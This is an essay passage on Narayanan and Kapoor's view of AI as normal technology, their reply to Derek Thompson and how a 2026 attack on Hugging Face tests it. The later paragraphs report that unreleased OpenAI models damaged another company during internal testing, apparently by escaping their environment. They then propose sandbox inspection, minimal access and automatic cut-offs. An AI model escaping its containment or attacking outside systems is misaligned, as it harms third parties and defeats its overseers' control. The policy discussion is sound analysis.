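The May essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unexpected abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products. They reply that such restrictions burden companies for harm that other people cause. They also think restrictions would gain little time, because public AI models are only months behind the best private ones. They would use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

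They admit that the transition will not be smooth and that the federal government has been bad at this kind of work. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, since resilience requires many agencies to act and pay for it. A restriction on a few companies may be less effective in the long run, but a government is more likely to carry it out.

They wrote this two months before the attack on Hugging Face. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays up to August 2026, has no title about the attack, so their earlier arguments are the closest thing to a response. The Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' hacking skills as a condition of release. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments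 held up well here, because restrictions meant to stop attackers had made the defenders' job harder, as they would have predicted.

The attack is much harder to reconcile with their claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. They expected organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut it down if it misbehaved. The models damaged another company before OpenAI had released them or trusted them with anything important. A law that covered only customers' uses would not have applied to the attack.

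Regulators could close this gap by treating internal testing as a use of AI, at least when a model can run code or might reach an outside network. Inspectors could then check the test environment and the shutdown system before each test, and OpenAI would have to report an escape even if no customer had used the model. Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend giving AI systems as little access as possible and installing automatic cut-offs. Both precautions would work equally well inside a laboratory.
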